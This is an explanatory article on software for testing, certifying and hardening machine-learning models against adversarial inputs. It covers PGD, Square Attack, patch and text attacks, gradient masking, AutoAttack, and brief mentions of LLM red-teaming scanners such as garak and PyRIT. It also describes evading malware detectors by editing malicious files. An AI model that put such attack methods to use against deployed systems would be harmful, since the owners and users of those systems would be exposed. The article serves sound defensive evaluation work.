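# Software for Testing, Certifying and Improving the Robustness of Machine Learning Models

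## What does a robustness toolkit do?

A robustness toolkit is software that helps a developer test how a trained machine learning model behaves when its inputs change, and make the model less sensitive to those changes. An attacker may cause the changes, or they may come from ordinary circumstances such as poor light, a compressed image file or a typing error. Many toolkits are open-source Python libraries. A developer connects a model to the library, supplies test inputs with their correct answers and, depending on the tool, gets back altered inputs, accuracy figures, proofs or a retrained model. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep its predictions reliable under specified changes in its input data. The changes must be specified because no model withstands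 every possible change, and a tool measures robustness only to the changes its user has described.

These tools look for the kind of failure shown in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and this changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. They changed each number in the image by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

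"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes how many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have an average size of m. Shifting every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases the total by ε × m × n. A colour photograph can easily contain 150,000 values, so shifts too small to see can change the output substantially. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its shifts mostly cancel out. The paper reports that one network misread 89.4% of deliberately altered handwritten digits. Networks of the same kind trained on randomly noisy digits still misread between 86% and 91% of the deliberately altered ones.

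### Describing the change

A perturbation is a change made to an input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has perturbed on purpose to make the model get it wrong. An evasion attack changes inputs in this way while the model is in use, rather than tampering with the training data. Before any test or proof, the developer has to define a perturbation set, which is all the changed versions of an input that the test or proof will consider. Developers usually do this by choosing a measure of distance and a limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). The set then contains every input whose distance from the original is at most ε.

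*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) explains three common measures, or norms. L0 counts how many values differ between the original and the changed input. L2 is the straight-line distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of about 3.9 and an L0 distance of 150,528. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1, an L2 distance of about 1.7 and an L0 distance of 3. The single-pixel change is therefore a hundred times larger than the other under L∞ but less than half its size under L2. A perturbation budget, such as 0.5, can only be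 interpreted if its norm is also given.

Norms are popular because they are precise, but attackers need not stay within them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone disguising malicious software, who can make large changes as long as the program still works. The paper calls norm-based limits highly restricted as a picture of real threats, but defends their use because a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. However, a model that passes a norm-based test may still fail under other kinds of change.

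Fog, blur, sensor noise and compression are corruptions, natural degradations that nobody intends as an attack. A tool usually describes them by type and severity instead of by distance. They can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Tocchetti and colleagues mention a case in which Tesla's driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. By contrast, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes attacks that use printed spectacle frames to mislead face recognition, or black and white stickers to stop a classifier from recognising a road sign.

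A developer who samples natural changes learns how often the model fails on average, whereas an attack searches for the worst case, which sampling can easily miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If a thorough search finds no failure, that is strong evidence against accidental failures too, but only those within the same perturbation set. Heavy fog usually falls outside that set because it changes an image far more than most attack tests allow.

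### Describing the attacker

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A company that filters malware cares much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

The attacker's knowledge of the model determines which attacks are possible. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input value. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, sometimes just the final label. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More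 Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes computing effort in the description of the attacker, which is sensible because an attacker who can make ten million queries poses a different threat from one limited to ten.

Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box testing as a test against the worst-case adversary, though it can look unrealistic because few outsiders ever obtain a company's model weights. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography. Under this rule, a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks.

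### Testing, certifying and hardening

A robustness toolkit can test a model by searching for inputs that make it fail, certify a model by proving that no such inputs exist within a given set, or improve a model so that fewer of them exist.

To test a model with an attack, a toolkit needs the model, a criterion for success, a distance measure and an attack algorithm, according to *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017). The algorithm takes an input and its correct label and returns a perturbation that meets the criterion, if it finds one. The criterion can be that the model gives any wrong label, gives a chosen wrong label, or leaves the correct label out of its top few guesses. The access an attack needs to the model depends on the threat model. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library from IBM, black-box attacks need only a function that returns predictions, whereas white-box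 attacks also need functions that return gradients (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*). The user also specifies the permitted range of input values so that the library does not produce images with impossible colours.

Results come in two forms. With a fixed budget, the developer counts how many inputs the model still gets right after the attack. Alternatively, the tool searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each input, and the developer averages those distances over the test set:

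ρ(x) = the smallest distance d(x, x + δ) at which x + δ fools the model

R = the average of ρ(x) over all test inputs x

Foolbox takes the second approach, and also applies it to natural changes by increasing blur, noise or loss of contrast until the label changes. Rauber and colleagues warn that finding the smallest change that alters the label is close to impossible in practice. Attacks are heuristics (searches that follow the gradient or make educated guesses), and when one fails, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is robust. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, were more confident, and told researchers that high accuracy against their library's attacks corresponds to a robust model. Rauber and colleagues' warning has better support, because Carlini and colleagues, several of whom also worked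 on CleverHans, cite many published defences that looked strong until someone attacked them properly.

Where certification succeeds, it removes that doubt. A verifier takes in a network, a perturbation set and a property, typically that the label stays correct for every input in the set. It analyzes the whole set at once instead of trying members one by one. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or no verdict because time ran out or its approximations were too coarse. Users rely on the verifier's soundness, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true. Vassilev and colleagues identify the amount of computation as the main obstacle to formal verification. They also describe randomized smoothing, a certification method that evaluates a model by its predictions under added noise and reduces accuracy somewhat.

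Hardening takes in a model, its training data and usually an attack, and returns a model with new weights. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. The CleverHans version averages the model's error on ordinary inputs with its error on adversarial ones, and changes nothing else in the training procedure. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they trained and tested with the same fast attack, and the hardened model was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong. ART also offers tools that clean up an input before the model receives it, for instance by JPEG compression, and tools that flag inputs that look manipulated.

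### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test images and chooses a perturbation set that lets each pixel value change by at most 0.01 (an L∞ bound). The model labels 920 of the unchanged images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. The developer then runs an attack, which finds allowed changes that make the model mislabel 300 of those 920 images. The model still labels 620 correctly, so its empirical robust accuracy is 62%.

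Next the developer runs a verifier. It proves for 450 images that no change in the set can change the model's correct answer, so certified accuracy is 45%. The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right in every version in the set. It is at least 45% if the proofs are valid, and at most 62% because the attack made the model fail on the other 38%. The remaining 170 images are undecided because the attack found no failure and the verifier found no proof. A stronger attack might break some of them, and a verifier with more time might prove others robust.

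All the percentages use the full 1,000 images, including the 80 that the model got wrong from the start. Dividing by 920 instead would turn 62% into 67% without any change in the model, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing published figures. The 450 images proved safe must all be among the 620 that survived the attack. If the attack breaks an image that the verifier has proved safe, then one of the tools has a fault, or the two runs used different models or perturbation sets.

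Every figure except clean accuracy holds only for the chosen perturbation set. If the developer doubles the budget to 0.02, true robust accuracy cannot rise, because the larger set contains the smaller one. The developer cannot conclude anything from these figures about rotation, fog or a sticker on a road sign. Criticism of a defence must also respect this limit to be fair. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence claimed to be robust up to an L2 distance of 1.5. An adversarial example outside that distance may show that the claim is of little practical use, but does not make it false.

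### The families of tools and their history

Developers can find these functions in separate packages or together in one. The table groups some well-known tools by their main use.

| Family | What the user supplies | What the tool returns | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack libraries | A model, labelled inputs, a budget or distance measure | Adversarial examples, from which the user computes empirical robust accuracy | CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks |
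| Generators of natural changes | Inputs, a type of change and often a severity | Degraded inputs on which to score the model | imagecorruptions (images), TextFlint (text) |
| Verifiers | A network, a perturbation set and a property | A proof, a counterexample or no verdict | alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou |
| Hardening tools | A model, training data and usually an attack | A retrained model | ART, AdverTorch |
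| Scanners for language models | Access to a model or application, attack prompts and a way to judge the replies | A record of failures and an attack success rate | garak, PyRIT |

Robustness toolkits have no fixed scope. Owotogbe and colleagues, who examined 28 open-source tools, count 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART, against 55 attacks and no defences in Foolbox. Evasion accounts for 89.1% of the attack support they recorded. ART covers more types of threat than most tools. Besides evasion, IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists poisoning (tampering with training data), extraction (stealing a model through repeated queries) and inference (attacking the privacy of the training data).

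Small libraries for attacking classifiers predate the better-known packages; *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists AdversariaLib and ALFASVMLib alongside CleverHans. CleverHans, released in 2016, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares the horse to models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. Papernot and colleagues built the library because a good score could mean either a robust model or a badly programmed attack, and researchers needed a shared implementation to tell which. Foolbox followed in 2017 with more than 15 attacks that worked across several machine learning frameworks. IBM released ART in 2018 and presented it as a way to measure robustness, harden models and detect suspicious inputs at run time, as SecurityWeek reported in *IBM Releases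 Open Source AI Security Tool*. IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation's AI and data arm in 2020. New releases in Owotogbe and colleagues' sample peaked in 2019, and many of the older projects have since become inactive. Tools for language models came later, including PromptBench in 2023 and LLMart in 2024. They also include the scanners garak, now an NVIDIA project, and Microsoft's PyRIT, which send hostile prompts to a model and check its replies.

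## How do attack libraries search for inputs that break a model?

An attack library searches a perturbation set for an input the model gets wrong. The set is usually too large to check in full. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph can only stay the same or change by one step up or down, the set has 3 to the power of 150,528 members. The library needs a rule for choosing what to try next. The most common rule follows the model's gradient, and others rely only on the scores or labels the model returns. For text, tables and computer programs, the library also needs a list of permitted edits, because small numerical shifts make no sense in these kinds of data.

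### The common design

ART, Foolbox, Torchattacks and SecML-Torch (by Maura Pintor and Luca Demetrio) all work in roughly the same way. A wrapper gives the model a standard interface, and an attack object holds parameters such as the norm, budget, step size and number of steps. A loop runs the attack on batches of test inputs and collects the altered versions, and a metric then scores the model on them.

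An example in the SecML-Torch documentation does all of this in a few lines of code. The developer creates a PGD attack (explained below) with an L2 budget of 0.4 and 100 steps of size 0.01, and applies it to a model and a data loader, the standard PyTorch object that supplies test data in batches. The attack returns a second loader containing the altered inputs, and an accuracy function scores the model on them. In an earlier example, the developer also had to wrap the model by hand, but the current one uses a PyTorch model directly.

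The other three libraries differ in the details. In ART, the developer wraps the model in an "estimator", passes the estimator to an attack and calls the attack's `generate` method on the inputs. Foolbox's wrapper records the permitted range of input values, and its attacks accept a list of budgets. Torchattacks takes a PyTorch model and returns altered images, and the developer then computes the model's accuracy on them.

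| Library | Frameworks | Data | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, MXNet, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, GPy | Images, tables, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, plus defences and certification |
| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Images in its introductory example | Evasion attacks that use gradients or only the model's decisions |
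| Torchattacks | PyTorch | Images with values from 0 to 1 | Evasion attacks, including many variants of PGD |
| SecML-Torch | PyTorch | Batches from a PyTorch data loader | Three evasion attacks of its own, others borrowed from Foolbox and Adversarial Library, and two kinds of poisoning |

The breadth of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox matters most to developers whose model is not a neural network. Its estimators cover random forests, support vector machines and other classical models, and it includes an attack written for decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

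Supporting several frameworks can make an attack library slower. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Foolbox Native* that the original Foolbox was slow because it supported several frameworks by passing data through NumPy, a general numerical library. They rewrote every attack so that the same code runs directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. They also wrote that ART had the same speed problem as the old Foolbox. That criticism may be out of date for some attacks, since ART now lists separate PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of PGD beside the NumPy one.

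Developers can easily get the scale of the inputs wrong. Many image models expect normalised values, which are pixel values minus an average, divided by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a shift of 8/255 in the normalised values is only 2/255 in the actual image, so the test allows a quarter of the intended change. Torchattacks' *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* page describes a setting for declaring the average and standard deviation.

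Default budgets also vary. Torchattacks sets ε to 8/255, or about 0.03, for PGD, while ART sets it to 0.3 for AutoAttack, a bundle of several attacks. Two developers who keep the defaults could run tests with budgets that differ almost tenfold.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard gradient attack in all four libraries. Torchattacks credits it to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which treats robust training as two nested searches. The inner search uses PGD to look for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss, and the outer search adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss.

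The attack needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the input. The Torchattacks source code does this as follows for an L∞ budget:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every input value, and clip the result to the valid range of 0 to 1.
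2. Run the model and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε away from its original, pull it back to exactly ε away. Clip to the valid range again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, one round is

x(t+1) = P[ x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

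Here x(t) is the altered input after t rounds, y is the correct label, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each component, +1 or −1. P projects a point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. With an L2 budget, it does this by shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

Discarding the size of the gradient suits the L∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any value. Once one value has moved by α, all the others can move by α without increasing the norm. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack from 2014 is the special case of PGD with a single step of size ε and no random start. PGD takes several smaller steps because a gradient describes the model accurately only near the point where the library computed it. The random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the set.

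For a targeted attack, the code lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

### PGD on two numbers

Consider a model with two inputs, a and b, that computes the score 2a − b − 0.1. It answers "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" if it is negative. At the point (0.5, 0.4) the score is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the answer is class A, which we assume is correct.

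To raise the loss, the attack has to lower the score, which it can do by reducing a and increasing b. With a step size of 0.1 and no random start, each step subtracts 0.1 from a and adds 0.1 to b.

| Stage | a | b | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| After step 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| After step 2, with ε = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | B |
| After step 2, with ε = 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | A |

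With a budget of 0.2, the second step stays within the set and changes the answer. With a budget of 0.15, the second step leaves the set, so the projection pulls a back to 0.35 and b back to 0.55. The score is then 0.05, and the answer is still class A. Further steps would not help, because each would push in the same direction and the projection would undo it.

This model is simple enough to check exactly. If a and b may each change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε. Lowering it from 0.5 to zero therefore takes ε = 0.5/3, or about 0.167. The attack with a budget of 0.15 failed because no input within that budget could bring the score to zero, but a budget of 0.2 is large enough.

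If the developer had allowed only one step with the budget of 0.2, the attack would have stopped at a score of 0.2, and the developer would have wrongly recorded the point as robust. The same arithmetic applies to Torchattacks, where the default budget is 8/255 and a value that starts at one edge of its permitted range has to travel 16/255 to reach the other. The default of ten steps of 2/255 covers that distance, but the usage example in the same documentation has ten steps of 1/255, which total only 10/255. With those smaller steps, the attack may still succeed, but it cannot reach every part of the permitted set from every starting point.

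Real networks also lack the exact check, because their gradients change from place to place and no simple formula gives the limit.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. On the two-number model, a perfect minimum-norm attack would return a perturbation of size about 0.167.

The shortest route to a score of zero depends on the norm. Under L2, it moves the point from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5), a distance of about 0.22. It changes a twice as much as b because a has twice the weight, whereas the L∞ attack changed both equally.

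The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) finds such perturbations by adjusting the budget as it searches. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) describes versions for the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. As *HO-FMN* (2024) explains, the search starts from the unchanged input with no limit on the perturbation, then alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the budget, reducing it while the current input fools the model. The other moves the input towards the region where the model is wrong, within the current budget. In Pintor's experiments, FMN found smaller perturbations in less time than existing L0, L1 and L∞ attacks and roughly matched the best L2 attacks. These results come from the attack's own developers, but other researchers can check them using the FMN implementations in SecML-Torch, Foolbox and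 Adversarial Library.

The older Carlini–Wagner attack, which ART and Torchattacks both offer, has the same goal but minimises the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for leaving the model's answer correct.

A minimum-norm attack yields more information per run than a fixed-budget attack, which has to run again for each new budget. From the distances it finds for the test inputs, a developer can calculate the empirical robust accuracy at any budget, which is the share of inputs that the model originally got right and whose distance is greater than that budget. However, each distance is only an upper limit on the true minimum distance.

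Developers can also approximate this by running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets. Rauber and colleagues' example for Foolbox 3 uses eight, from 0 to 1.0. A budget of 0 gives clean accuracy, while a budget of 1.0 lets the attack turn any image into any other if pixel values lie between 0 and 1. On the two-number model, the attack would fail at 0.1 and succeed at 0.3, the next budget, so the limit lies somewhere between them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) call a plot of performance against growing perturbations a security evaluation curve, and their library, *secml*, draws one automatically. A curve is more useful than a single figure when nobody knows how large a change an attacker could make.

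### Attacks that only query the model

In a black-box test, the attacker can still estimate a gradient if the model returns scores, by raising one input value at a time slightly and measuring how the scores change. A full estimate for the 150,528-number photograph takes at least 150,528 queries, and each step of the attack needs a new estimate. Much of the research on query-only attacks is therefore about reducing the number of queries.

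Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispense with gradients altogether. Their attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels, using the full budget, and queries the model again. It keeps the change if the scores have moved closer to a mistake. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) adds that the squares become smaller on a preset schedule, so the search makes coarse changes first and finer ones later. The attack tries to lower the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) defines as

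margin = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

If the correct label scores 3.1 and the highest-scoring wrong label scores 2.4, the margin is 0.7. The model gives the wrong answer once the margin falls below zero.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than a recent leading L∞ attack of the same kind. It also sometimes succeeded more often than white-box gradient attacks, despite using less information. This is probably because some models have gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions even when adversarial examples lie nearby, which does not affect random search. A white-box attacker can run Square Attack too, so it makes sense to include it even when the weights are available.

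Decision-based attacks work on systems that return only a label. Foolbox provides the reference versions of two well-known ones, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. The Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original, rejecting any move that would restore the correct label. Because it looks for the smallest change that still fools the model, it is also a minimum-norm attack. HopSkipJump also works along the boundary between correct and incorrect labels, but it uses batches of queries to estimate which direction to move in.

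An attacker who cannot query the model may attack a substitute model and hope that the same inputs fool the real one. Torchattacks contains several PGD variants meant for this. One randomly resizes the image during the search so that the perturbation depends less on the details of the substitute.

No single attack is best in every setting. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* compares attacks on seven datasets, using threat models that account for the computation an attack requires, and reports that the ranking depends heavily on the type of data, the robustness of the model and the threat model. It recommends that researchers consider more than the few attacks in common use. This is the main reason for a developer to use a library with many attacks, since trying a second or third takes only a few lines of code.

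### Patches

A patch attack can change the pixels in one region of an image by any amount but must leave the rest unchanged, much as a sticker covers only part of a road sign. The developer usually trains one patch to work on many images, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for each image.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) can search for an adversarial patch, a sticker designed to make a model predict a label the attacker has chosen. According to the *art.attacks.evasion* page, ART pastes the patch onto training images at random sizes and angles and adjusts its pixels to push the model towards that label. By default, the patch rotates by up to 22.5 degrees, its scale varies between 0.1 and 1.0 relative to the input, and the search runs for 500 steps. The PyTorch version can also make the patch round or square, fix its location and simulate a change of perspective. Varying the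 patch's appearance matters because an attacker cannot control exactly how a camera will see it. A patch that works on screen could still fail when printed, because colours and lighting differ.

### Text

PGD cannot be applied directly to a sentence. There is no word 0.01 away from "good", and a single replacement can reverse the meaning. TextAttack, a Python library for attacking language classifiers and translation systems, therefore builds each attack from four parts:

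- The goal function scores a text and decides whether the attack has succeeded, for instance because the predicted label has changed.
- The transformation takes a text and produces candidate edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters.
- The constraints reject candidates that break a rule, such as a limit on the number of changed words.
- The search method decides which candidates to pursue.

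The transformation and the constraints together define the perturbation set, as ε does for images. Roth, Gao and colleagues surveyed attacks that change individual words or characters and concluded that all of them are configurations of the same four components.

TextFooler, one of the attacks that TextAttack reproduces, is a typical case. Suppose a classifier labels the review "a charming and often funny film" as positive. The search first ranks the words by how much each contributes to that label, and "charming" may rank highest. The transformation proposes replacements with similar meanings. The constraints discard any that are too distant in meaning, belong to a different part of speech or change the sense of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a separate language model. The search keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label, then moves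 to the next word until the label changes or no words are left. This greedy search takes the best option at each step and never goes back, so it can miss combinations of replacements that would have changed the label.

Because the four parts are separate, a developer can replace one and keep the others. This also helps when comparing attacks, which is harder for text than for images. TextAttack's developers advise against comparing its ready-made attacks directly because their constraints differ, so a higher success rate may come from a better search or from looser constraints. One of TextAttack's own examples lets the attack change up to 75% of the words in a text, while another, on the TextAttack package page, allows two words. If three quarters of the words are replaced, the original label may no longer be correct, in which case the model is not wrong to change its prediction.

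### Tables and programs

Attacks on tabular data and software must follow stricter rules than attacks on images. An altered loan application must still contain a whole number of dependants, and its monthly and annual incomes must agree. An altered malicious program must still work. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that most attacks were designed for images, whose values are numerical, continuous and independent of one another. Few other kinds of input have all three properties.

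Attacks are also harder when the model receives features extracted from the input instead of the input itself. A malware detector, for example, may receive a program's length and the libraries it uses. An attack can follow the gradient to features that the detector would accept, but there may be no working program with those features. The extraction step has no gradient, so the attack cannot follow the gradient back to the file.

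URET, a toolkit from IBM Research, avoids this by editing the original object and extracting the features afterwards. It searches a graph in which each point is a version of the input and each link is a permitted edit. The user specifies the data type, the edits, and the rules for scoring and choosing the next point. The user can also declare constraints and dependencies between features, which URET enforces during the search. An earlier framework by Kulynych and colleagues used A*, an algorithm that finds the shortest sequence of edits under certain assumptions. URET offers several search methods, some of which are faster but succeed less often.

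Eykholt and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer ignores these constraints. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another on adversarial feature lists from an image-style attack, then attacked both with valid inputs from URET. Training on the unrealistic examples raised accuracy under attack from 19% to 29% but lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 82%.

*secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021) tests Windows malware detectors by editing malicious files without changing what the programs do. Its white-box attacks use gradients to choose the new content, while its black-box attacks use a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates). Demetrio and Biggio tried the library on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes and initially detected every malicious sample in the test. After 50 rounds of white-box search,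 the detection rate was 5% with one type of edit and 80% with another. Of the four types of edit tested with both kinds of attack, white-box search lowered detection further for three. For the fourth, 500 black-box queries lowered detection to 65%, compared with 80% for the white-box attack. A developer who had tried only the weakest edit would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

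## When can a developer trust the result of an attack?

When an attack succeeds, the developer can confirm the result by running the model on the altered input and seeing the wrong answer. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. The attack may have stopped too early, as the one-step attack on the two-number model did. It may also have used a loss that guided the search poorly, followed an uninformative gradient, or contained a programming error. Each of these faults raises the model's empirical robust accuracy, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

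### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but no useful gradient for an attack to follow. On the two-number model, PGD with a budget of 0.2 changed the answer by moving the input from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.6). Suppose the developer adds a defence that rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a or b no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero, and PGD without a random start never moves. The developer records the point as robust, but (0.3, 0.6) is still within the budget, and the model still gives the wrong answer there because rounding doesn't change those inputs.

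*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, keeping to the threat model in each defence's own paper.

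"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways in which defences obfuscate gradients, and a way around each. Some defences include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. With Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs that operation normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing, and PGD again reaches (0.3, 0.6). Other defences transform the input at random, so a single gradient is misleading. With Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. Defences that repeat a computation many times can make the gradient vanish or explode, which the attacker can avoid by rewriting the problem in different variables.

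Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every input.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

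Any of these signs should make a developer distrust the result, but their absence is only weak evidence that the result is reliable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test. It studies defences that inject random noise into a network and concludes that the five signs miss some cases of obfuscation.

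### The DEEPSEC critique

A platform that runs many attacks can still give misleading results. Ling and colleagues built DEEPSEC to compare attacks and defences systematically. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) found serious faults in its design and code. DEEPSEC created adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on the defended ones. This shows only whether the examples transfer to the defended models, whereas a white-box attacker would attack those models directly.

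DEEPSEC also averaged each defence's results over many attacks. If a model keeps 90% accuracy against four attacks and 0% against a fifth, its average is 72%, but an attacker would use the fifth. Security depends on the worst case, so a developer should count an input as robust only if no attack makes the model misclassify it.

Several of DEEPSEC's attacks were also weaker than they should have been. Its version of Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits, while Carlini's version succeeded on 66% against the same model. Another attack reached 76% in DEEPSEC and 95% in CleverHans. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. One of DEEPSEC's tables should have raised suspicion because it showed an attacker succeeding less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A larger budget can't hurt an attacker,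 so the search must have failed.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer has fewer choices to get wrong. It counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore the whole perturbation set. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far.

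The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model is extremely confident, that probability rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore gave the other version a new loss, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest score of any other label) / (highest score − third-highest score)

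Suppose the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5. The DLR loss is then −2/5. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the model's answers and the DLR loss stay the same, but the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The effect can be large. On one model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%.

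The remaining two attacks are FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries without using gradients. FAB and the DLR version of APGD each try nine wrong labels as targets, and all three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the model's own paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts. Every drop comes from adversarial examples that the attack found, which is strong evidence that the original tests were too weak. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

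*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. Researchers submit models, and the benchmark tests every model with the same ensemble. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defences on the leaderboard, each listed with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which is lower if another attack has done better. The benchmark also flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, but points out that it has no unhardened models for comparison.

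### Diagnosing a failed attack

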